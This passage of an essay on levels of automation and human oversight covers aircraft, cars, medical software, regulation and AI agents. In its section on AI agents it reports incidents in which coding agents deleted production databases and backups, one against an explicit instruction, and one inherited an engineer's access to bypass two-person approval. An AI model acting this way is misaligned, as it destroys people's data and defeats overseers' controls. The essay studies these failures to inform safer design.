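The decision therefore meets the condition about time, but no action a machine could take is reliably safe. Inagaki's conclusion that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority fits these accidents. Airlines deal with the lack of time mostly by deciding in advance. The crew calculate V1 at the gate, where they can check it, and only have to apply it on the runway. Automation can help without making the decision. For example, many airliners hold back minor warnings during the fast part of the takeoff so that the crew aren't tempted to stop for a trivial fault.

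### Ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too much on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes caused 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, so the manufacturer, the US Air Force and NASA developed a system that takes over the controls.

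The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to approve the manoeuvre but can override it. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a training flight. The software levelled the wings and began the climb, and he woke up in time to complete it.

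The system is accurate because it acts late. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* describes how engineers avoided false alarms by making the system wait until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. By then it is much too late for a person to understand a warning and respond. An earlier trigger would leave time for human approval, but it would also produce more false alarms, and pilots might switch the system off.

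The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version of the software, ranks avoiding collisions third among the design's priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. If the system cannot verify the data from its orientation sensors, it turns itself off, because a pull-up based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground. A fighter has enough thrust for a single escape manoeuvre to work almost anywhere. Slower aircraft climb less well, so the software has to choose from at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right.

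Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the current total may be higher. Counting a save also requires judging whether the pilot would have crashed without the system, which is easy when he was unconscious and harder when he was only distracted. Perhaps better evidence is that, according to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s with the system had gone more than eight years without a crash of the kind it is designed to prevent.

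Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure before the Air Force introduced the system. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.8 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Even that rate is good for a system that acts only when the aircraft is about to crash anyway, though it would be poor for one that had to work on every flight.

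### What makes automatic action safe

Reactor shutdown and ground collision avoidance have a narrow trigger and a known safe action, and they do little harm if they act wrongly. The table compares them with the takeoff decision and with the original flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

| Case | Trigger | Action | Cost of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | A measurement passes a set limit | Shut down and keep cooling | Usually lost electricity |
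| Ground collision avoidance | The predicted path meets the ground and almost no time is left | Level the wings and climb | Usually a brief interruption |
| Aborting after V1 | The aircraft may be unable to fly, which is hard to detect | None is reliably safe | Possibly a fatal overrun |
| Original 737 MAX software | One sensor shows the nose too high | Push the nose down, repeatedly | Possibly the loss of the aircraft |

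A machine that acts without approval will sometimes act wrongly, so the case for high automation depends partly on how much harm its mistakes can do and whether they can be corrected. Missile defence leaves little time for human approval, but a wrong launch can kill a friendly crew, so lack of time alone is a weaker justification for automation there. Automated insulin delivery gets its safety mainly from small doses and frequent readings, which allow its mistakes to be corrected.

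Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. In that position, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Two sensors measured the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb, and do so again seconds after the pilots corrected it.

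A faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta on October 29, 2018. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before the crew lost control. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Neither exception in the 2000 paper applied. MCAS was not a last-second rescue, and Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback, assuming they would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the electric motor that moves the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the false reading also set off other alarms, which made the cause harder to find. A different crew had saved the Lion Air aircraft by switching off the motor the evening before its crash. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but the aircraft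 was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing made MCAS safer without lowering its level of automation. The revised software still acts without the pilots' approval, but it now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much, just as the collision avoidance system turns itself off when its data are doubtful. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

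### When nobody has to take over

In some light aircraft, the pilot is the only person on board who can fly. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button and a system called Garmin Autoland will choose an airport and land. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports a single recorded activation outside testing, which was successful. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only one time in 20 could also have succeeded once. But Autoland is worth having even if it is worse than a pilot, as long as it is better than a passenger who has never landed an aircraft.

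For cars the comparison is harder, because a capable driver is usually available. A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on some roads, but the driver has to watch and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless taxi carries passengers but no driver. Both steer and brake without waiting for approval, so the ten-level scale hardly separates them, even though the need for a human fallback is the important difference.

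Drivers are not very good at supervising automation. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention. As the weeks passed, they responded to the reminders faster, but they also looked away or did other things more often around the time of a reminder. They had apparently learned to respond to the reminders more than to supervise the system. The study included only 14 drivers and one model of car, so it can't show how common this is.

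Crash investigations have found the same weakness. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, linked 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by drivers in an investigation it closed in April 2024. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, which is normally long enough to brake or steer. These crashes show how supervision fails but not how often, because nobody counts the hazards that attentive drivers avoided.

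In January 2025, NHTSA expanded an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets people drive with their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Two BlueCruise cars had hit stationary vehicles at night in early 2024, killing three people. NHTSA found that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when the car was going 62 miles per hour or more, so that it wouldn't brake for false detections. Engineers made a similar tradeoff for the F-16 when they ranked avoiding collisions below avoiding interference with the pilot. But an F-16 pilot is flying the aircraft, while a BlueCruise driver may have stopped paying attention because the car does most of the driving.

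In August 2025, a Florida jury held a Tesla driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and injured her boyfriend. The driver had been looking for his dropped phone when the car ran through a junction. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system. Some cars had driven through red lights. A driver supervising such a car can't tell that it won't stop until it fails to slow down, which may leave a second or two to intervene.

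### Why risk may peak in the middle

Drivers probably check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, as people using decision aids in the laboratory did. In the invented example below, every machine error the driver fails to correct causes a crash, and a person driving without the machine would have four crashes per million miles.

| Car | Machine errors per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
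|---|---|---|---|
| Basic partial automation | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Better partial automation | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Very good partial automation | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Driverless | 1 | 100% (no driver) | 1 |

The basic system makes an error every 1,000 miles, which is often enough to keep the driver alert. The better system makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver misses 25 times as large a share of them, so crashes more than double. Risk falls again once errors are so rare that even a very inattentive driver can't cancel out the improvement.

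Simply removing the driver from the better system would raise its crashes from five to 100 per million miles. A driverless car is safer in this example only because its machine makes a hundredth as many errors. A manufacturer can also reduce the peak by monitoring the driver's eyes, limiting the system to easier roads, or giving enough warning before a handover. Giving enough warning requires the machine to detect its own limits, which most autonomous systems can't do, according to the engineer Amy Pritchett. In Aerospace America, she describes the supervisor's job as waiting for something to happen and then intervening fast enough.

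Nobody has measured the whole curve on real roads. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Drivers' inattention may have cancelled out the machine's help, or the machine may have made little difference either way. The peak is therefore a plausible prediction with some support from accidents and laboratory studies. Its height would depend on the car and how closely it monitors the driver.

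### Crash rates for driverless taxis

The largest body of evidence on cars without a human fallback comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

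| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and they include crashes that were somebody else's fault. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48 percent below the expected number, perhaps because a car can do little to stop others from running into it.

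Waymo produced these figures itself, which is a reason for caution. But it has to report its injury crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data behind its calculations, and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

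The comparison group is a more serious limitation because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars without modern safety features. Beating this group shows that replacing average driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries, but not that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for alert, unimpaired drivers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

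We can't fairly compare Waymo's crash rates with those of partially automated cars, because the two kinds of car drive on different roads and their makers count crashes differently. Waymo's results support the no-fallback exception by showing that a car can do well without a driver, but they don't directly measure the harm of keeping an inattentive one.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can still request guidance from remote staff when a situation is unclear. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation at about the same time. The staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked streets. Stopping is usually safe when one car needs guidance, but it is less safe when dozens stop at once and an ambulance needs to get through.

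### Rare fatal crashes

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so the 95 percent reduction does not measure deaths alone. A separate figure for deaths would also be uncertain, because so few would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 3.3. That rate includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

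If each death happened in a separate crash, a fleet as dangerous as the national average would have one fatal crash or none about 16 percent of the time. A fleet half as dangerous would have two or more nearly half the time, so either fleet could produce the same small count. Smaller samples are even less informative. Waymo calculated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. A driver with that rate would have none about 30 percent of the time, so a clean record there is only weak evidence of greater safety.

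Individual fatal crashes are also hard to interpret. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo could hardly have prevented the crash, but the crash still counts as a fatal one involving a Waymo. There have been so few deaths that including or excluding a single case can change the estimated rate by half.

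Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since many fatal crashes begin the same way as less serious ones. But a rare software fault could kill people without first causing many minor crashes. Waymo also updates its software regularly, so miles driven under an older version are weaker evidence about the current one. The comparison covers only surface streets, but in late 2025 Waymo began carrying the public on freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

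## How limits on automation are set

Waymo can judge its cars by their crash record over millions of miles, but most designers have to limit a machine's authority long before they have such a record. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a procedure for setting these limits in 2000. Regulators of medical software, cars and AI now apply parts of its reasoning, mostly without using the ten levels of automation.

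### The procedure from 2000

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a procedure in which a designer picks a stage, such as analysing information or selecting a decision, and chooses an initial level of automation for it. She then tests how people perform, looking at mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If people get worse at their part of the job, she changes the level. If they don't, she considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision, and may still have to change the level. She repeats this for every stage.

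Suppose a hospital wants its insulin program to run the pump at level 5. In a simulator, nurses with an approval button finish their rounds sooner but stop only 40 of 100 planted errors, compared with 70 when they set the pump themselves. The hospital redesigns the approval screen, and the nurses now stop 70 at level 5 as well. But if the program gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and the ward gives 200 doses a day, a wrong dose still reaches a patient about every 17 days. That is too often for a drug that can put someone in a coma, so the hospital has to improve the program, add an automatic dose limit or reconsider the level. (These numbers are invented.)

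The procedure doesn't specify how much operator awareness a designer may give up for a lighter workload, so two careful teams could choose different levels of automation for the same pump. The order of its steps is also a little inefficient when lives are at stake, because a rough estimate of the consequences of error can rule out some levels in an afternoon, before anyone has built a simulator.

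For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation of gathering and analysing information if the system proves reliable. They recommended high automation of decisions only where the risk is low, and otherwise the computer should at most suggest an option to the controller (level 4). Under these limits, a computer could predict by itself that two aircraft will come too close in ten minutes, and perhaps hand a routine flight over to the next controller. If several aircraft were converging near a thunderstorm, it could only suggest a new heading.

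The US National Research Council's committee on air traffic control had reached much the same conclusion. This is weak confirmation, though, because Wickens chaired the committee and Parasuraman helped edit its report.

### Error trapping and cockpit data entry

Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers who still automate a risky decision to a high level should automate the action less, so that a person has a last opportunity to catch a mistake. Suppose a ground computer selects a new route for an airliner and transmits it to the cockpit. The aircraft could load the route into its flight computer automatically, or display it for the pilot to type in. Typing takes longer and introduces errors, but the pilot at least has to read the route.

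Experiments with pilots give this rule less support than one might expect. In 1992 Hahn and Hansman sent pilots instructions that they should have rejected, and compared manual with automatic entry into the flight computer. Their results suggested that automatic entry might be better for catching the bad instructions, perhaps because pilots who weren't busy typing could think about where the new route would take them.

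Requiring the operator's consent before automation acts also has a mixed record. *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), reports that experienced pilots prefer automation that cannot act until they agree. But Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a conflict hidden in an instruction or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, and they did worse under time pressure.

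Near Cali, a pilot entered the beacon's code by hand and still did not catch the error. A deliberate act seems to catch errors only if it makes the person compare the decision with information the machine did not supply. For example, a hospital could require the nurse to look up and enter the patient's previous dose before the pump unlocks, which would take perhaps 20 seconds.

### Rules for medical software

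In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a matrix that sorts medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for. Software in the highest category, IV, has the greatest potential impact on patients and calls for the most scrutiny.

| Patient's condition | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
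|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The matrix follows reasoning close to that of the 2000 paper, but it uses the output's role in place of stage and level, and the patient's condition in place of error cost. Both substitutes are rough. A program whose diagnosis a doctor acts on at once and a program that runs a pump by itself can both fall in the right-hand column, although only the first leaves a person who could stop an error. A serious condition can involve both errors that a blood test reveals a week later and errors that nobody can undo. The matrix helps regulators decide how much evidence to demand, but it doesn't prohibit anything. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds guidance on describing what a program is for and which risks come from the software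 itself.

American law sets a clearer limit. Software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous glucose readings. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

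Under the last condition, the FDA considers both the level of automation and the time available. It reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because clinicians can't adequately consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't. A program that fails a condition is still allowed if its manufacturer meets the FDA's requirements for devices.

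In 2022 the FDA required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the FDA dropped this requirement in January 2026 and now tolerates a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Cooley, which advises device makers, also complains that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004.

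The concern is sound, though the citation gives it little support. Lyell and colleagues found the same problem in prescribing, and Qazi, Ali and colleagues found it in doctors using ChatGPT. The older requirement is harder to defend because Rovira and colleagues found that ranked lists misled people too, so showing a second recommendation would probably not have protected many patients.

A larger weakness is that a manufacturer can meet the fourth condition simply by making review possible. The FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether their design allows review. But a clinician can have the evidence in front of her and still not take it in, like 11 of the students in the space capsule experiment.

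### Controllability in cars

The car makers' standard ISO 26262 includes something close to a miss rate. For each way an electronic system could fail, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm. The three ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. The table gives the result for failures that could kill someone in everyday driving.

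| Drivers who could avoid the harm | Controllability rating | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent or more | C1, simple to control | B |
| 90 to 99 percent | C2, normally controllable | C |
| Fewer than 90 percent | C3, difficult or impossible to control | D |

The worst rating applies when more than one driver in ten would fail to avoid harm. In the space capsule experiment, about four students in ten failed to stop the aid's error. The tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that a designer who relies on a human check should normally assume the worst rating until tests show otherwise.

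The standard deals sensibly with cars that have no driver. Nobody inside can control a failure, so it is usually rated C3 and the engineering has to compensate. Partial automation is harder to rate. A failure that 95 percent of attentive drivers could handle may be too much for far more than 5 percent of them after months of watching the car steer itself, and an engineer who rates it for an attentive driver will set the safety level too low.

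ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Ford designed BlueCruise not to respond to stationary objects at high speed, so a car that hit one was working as intended. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause harm without malfunctioning.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

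The Act's requirement of "effective" human oversight does not set a level of automation, and it is about as open to interpretation as the "appropriate" human judgment in the Pentagon's weapons policy. A level 7 system that reports each action and has a stop button could comply if its errors are mild and reversible. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles level 5 with two approvers. The Act does not cover military AI.

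The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. Training in AI did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from ChatGPT's mistakes. A regulator could ask for something easier to verify, such as the share of planted errors that overseers stop.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. For AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, it is August 2, 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 counted medical devices among those products.

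The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get technical standards and guidelines before the requirements apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is understandable, since a requirement that uses the word "effective" is hard for a company to apply until someone has specified how to test for it. But hospitals and employers will be using these systems in the meantime.

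### High automation with high human control

All of these rules treat authority as something the machine gains and the person loses. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is a mistake and calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting". He puts automation and human control on separate axes, and argues that designers of complex systems should aim for high automation and high human control. A surgical robot, for example, automates fine movement, which gives the surgeon more precise control over the incision. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan, who was surprised that people had taken the published levels so seriously.

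Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, have to act with little human control because there is no time for it. He wants these to be designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored once they are in wide use. He also warns against too much human control. Many jets have an interlock that, for good reason, prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

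The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they use "control" differently. With a patient-operated pain pump, for example, the patient presses a button when she wants a dose, and the pump enforces a minimum interval and a maximum amount. She has a lot of control over her pain, and the pump is highly automated. But if she presses too soon, the pump withholds the dose and she can't override it. For any single decision, the designer still has to specify whether the person or the machine prevails and what happens if the person does nothing, which the ten-level scale was made to describe. Shneiderman's framework is more useful earlier, when a designer is looking for decisions to divide between person and machine.

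Others object that a scale of automation levels misdescribes people and machines that solve problems together. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, prefers to treat the person and the AI as two parts of one system whose performance depends on how well they complement each other. Shneiderman rejects calling computers teammates. Xu partly shares this concern and insists that people keep the leading role and the ultimate authority.

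The objection has some force, because the scale doesn't measure how well a person and a program work together. Suppose a program suggests 8 units of insulin, the nurse replies that the patient has barely eaten, the program revises its suggestion to 4, and she approves. That is level 5, but so is pressing the button without reading the screen, and the difference may decide whether the patient is harmed. The term "ultimate authority" doesn't distinguish the two cases either, and it doesn't specify what the pump does if the nurse is called away. A designer who wants to capture the quality of joint work would have to measure it, for example by planting errors to see whether the nurse catches them.

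### Levels that change with workload

Adaptive automation varies the level of automation to try to help people when they are busy without reducing their awareness and skill. O'Hara and Higgins found that it generally improves performance but has mixed effects on situation awareness and workload.

O'Hara and Higgins found only one study that directly tested whether periodically returning a task to people helps them catch automation failures. In that 1996 study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people who were not professional pilots fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. Some participants periodically had to monitor the engines themselves, and afterwards they were about 66 percent better at detecting failures of the automation. This suggests that a hospital could have nurses calculate a few doses by hand on every shift.

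Either the operator or the system has to trigger each change in the level of automation. Operators generally prefer to do it themselves, but this gives them an extra task when they are already busy. A system triggered by a drop in performance reacts only after the operator has started to struggle. Heart rate or brain activity might give earlier warning, but a measurement that hovers around the threshold could switch the automation on and off repeatedly. Any automatic switch can also leave people unsure which tasks are theirs.

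If high workload raises the level of automation for dangerous decisions, the machine gets more authority just when the person has the least attention to spare for checking it. It would be safer to keep the limit on decision automation fixed and let workload change how much the system does to gather information and carry out approved actions. O'Hara and Higgins report that adaptive automation tended to work better for acquiring information and implementing actions than for analysis and decisions, which fits this arrangement.

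A simpler kind of flexibility is to vary the level of automation with the stage of the task and the risk of the action. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The system collects and interprets information largely by itself, then ranks possible actions for the operator. It makes routine manoeuvres automatically but needs approval for safety-critical ones. Naval experts preferred this mix to a uniform level, but only four took part, and only two of them saw the mixed version.

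In one part of the design, however, a "human-approved" action goes ahead after either explicit approval or the end of a visible countdown. An action that proceeds because nobody objected is at level 6, even if it is labelled "human-approved". The design lets a navy lock critical tasks so that they can't switch to autonomous mode, but the lock would not stop an action from going ahead when the countdown ends. Anyone buying such a system should find out what it does when the operator doesn't respond.

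### Limits for AI agents

Most proposals for AI agents since 2025 define levels by the user's role, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang did with their scale from operator to observer. They also suggested that an outside body could certify the highest level at which a given agent may run. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) goes further and argues that risks to people grow as they cede more control, and that nobody should build agents at the top level. Such a ban is easy to state, but it is harder to decide what limits to set at the lower levels, where nearly all current agents operate.

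Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and coded whether the user was involved in every step (453 incidents) or the agent took the lead (242). All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but the split was especially uneven for failures that were visible but that nobody could stop in time. Of those 60 incidents, 54 involved agents that took the lead. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

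Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. Their data don't establish that lower autonomy leaves failures just as likely, because they collected only failures, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely at each level. Lower autonomy could prevent nine in ten failures, and every kind would still appear in the news. The researchers acknowledge that their counts don't measure how common the failures are.

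Wang and colleagues' criticism of approval steps is better supported. An agent can skip the step, or the step may not cover the operation that matters. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to a live system, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Another agent deleted a company founder's database after he had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues point out that a ban typed into a prompt is only "a request the agent weighs against others". A limit on a dangerous action therefore belongs in the agent's permissions, where no instruction can override it. They also note that an undo button is useless if the action has destroyed what the button needs to work.

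For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model classify almost a million actions by customer-built agents. About 80 percent came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and about 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. That small share is reassuring, but if irreversible actions lacked a person as often as the rest, roughly 2,000 of every million actions would be both irreversible and unsupervised. The figures also can't show whether the person involved would have noticed a mistake.

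The same study found that people who used Anthropic's coding agent approved fewer steps as they gained experience. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, or from about level 5 to level 7. This may be sensible when a programmer can restore the code from a saved copy, but it would be a bad way to supervise prescriptions, because harm to a patient may not be reversible.

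### A new case: medicines at hospital discharge

An AI agent might adjust the medicines of a 74-year-old man with heart failure who is going home today after a hospital stay for pneumonia. He normally takes ten medicines, including ramipril, which protects his heart but can harm weakened kidneys. His doctors paused it because his kidneys got worse during the infection. Somebody now has to decide whether he should restart it, when, and at what dose.

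If the patient restarts the drug too early, his kidneys may fail or his potassium may rise to a level that can stop his heart. If nobody restarts it, his heart failure may slowly worsen. On the ward, the next morning's blood test would reveal that he had restarted too early. At home he may have no blood test for weeks, so an error in the same decision is much more dangerous on the day he leaves than it was the day before.

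Suppose the hospital proposes level 5 for everything, so that the agent prepares the whole list, a doctor signs once, and the agent sends the prescriptions to the pharmacy. A doctor signing once for ten medicines may skim the list, especially on a busy afternoon with six patients waiting to leave. She would be more likely to skim because the agent would usually be right. The proposal would probably fail the test of human performance, and the possible harm from an error rules it out for ramipril in any case. The limits below are a judgement based on evidence from other tasks, which may not transfer exactly because discharge has its own pressures.

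| Stage | Limit | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | Asks the patient what he actually takes |
| Information analysis | High for comparing lists and flagging conflicts | Explains any change that the records don't explain |
| Decision selection | Level 4 for starting, stopping, restarting or changing a medicine; level 5 for continuing one unchanged | Makes each change separately |
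| Action implementation | Manual for changes; automatic after approval for the rest | Writes and sends the prescription for each change |

The agent can collect records from the ward, the family doctor and the pharmacy faster and more completely than a tired junior doctor. It should show which records are missing or old. But the records only list prescriptions, and the patient may have stopped taking a tablet months ago because it made him dizzy. A nurse or pharmacist should ask him, or whoever fills his pill box, what he takes, because the answer doesn't depend on the records the agent has read.

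For analysis, the agent can compare the medicine lists from before and during the stay, check for interactions and plot his kidney tests. It should not give a reason for a change if the records contain none. A doctor who reads "Ramipril paused, reason not recorded" is prompted to find out why, but a plausible invented reason would influence her much as a recommendation does. The agent should also show which medicines it has left off the new list, since a missing drug is easy to overlook.

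At the decision stage, the agent may suggest restarting ramipril at a low dose in a week, after a blood test. The doctor could make her own choice before she sees the suggestion, as clinicians did in the Nairobi trial. This takes time, so the hospital might reserve it for drugs such as insulin, blood thinners and ramipril. Continuing an unchanged eye drop needs much less scrutiny, so the agent can prepare it and the doctor can approve it with one press, provided the analysis has flagged no conflict.

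The lower limit on action follows the 2000 rule on error trapping. For each change, the doctor writes the prescription herself and enters the latest kidney result, which she has to look up in the laboratory system. Cockpit evidence suggests that copying the agent's dose would add little protection, but looking up an independent number might prevent a bad restart. The agent should not have permission to send these prescriptions. It also should not work through the doctor's account, because it could gain her permissions, as Amazon's agent gained the engineer's.

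American rules would treat parts of this agent differently. The FDA lists software that gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions for discharge papers among the kinds that can avoid regulation as a device. An agent that selected the treatment and sent the prescription by itself would no longer support a clinician's decision, so the FDA would probably regulate it. If heart failure counts as a serious condition in the IMDRF matrix, going from supporting the decision to making it would move the software from category I or II to category III.

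The hospital could later raise these limits for some medicines. It would first need to plant errors in simulated discharges and count how many the doctors stop, and then monitor real patients after they go home. A pharmacist's call on the third day and a blood test after a week would reveal many mistaken restarts while a doctor could still correct them. Level 5 might then become reasonable for restarting ramipril at its lowest dose in patients whose kidneys have fully recovered.
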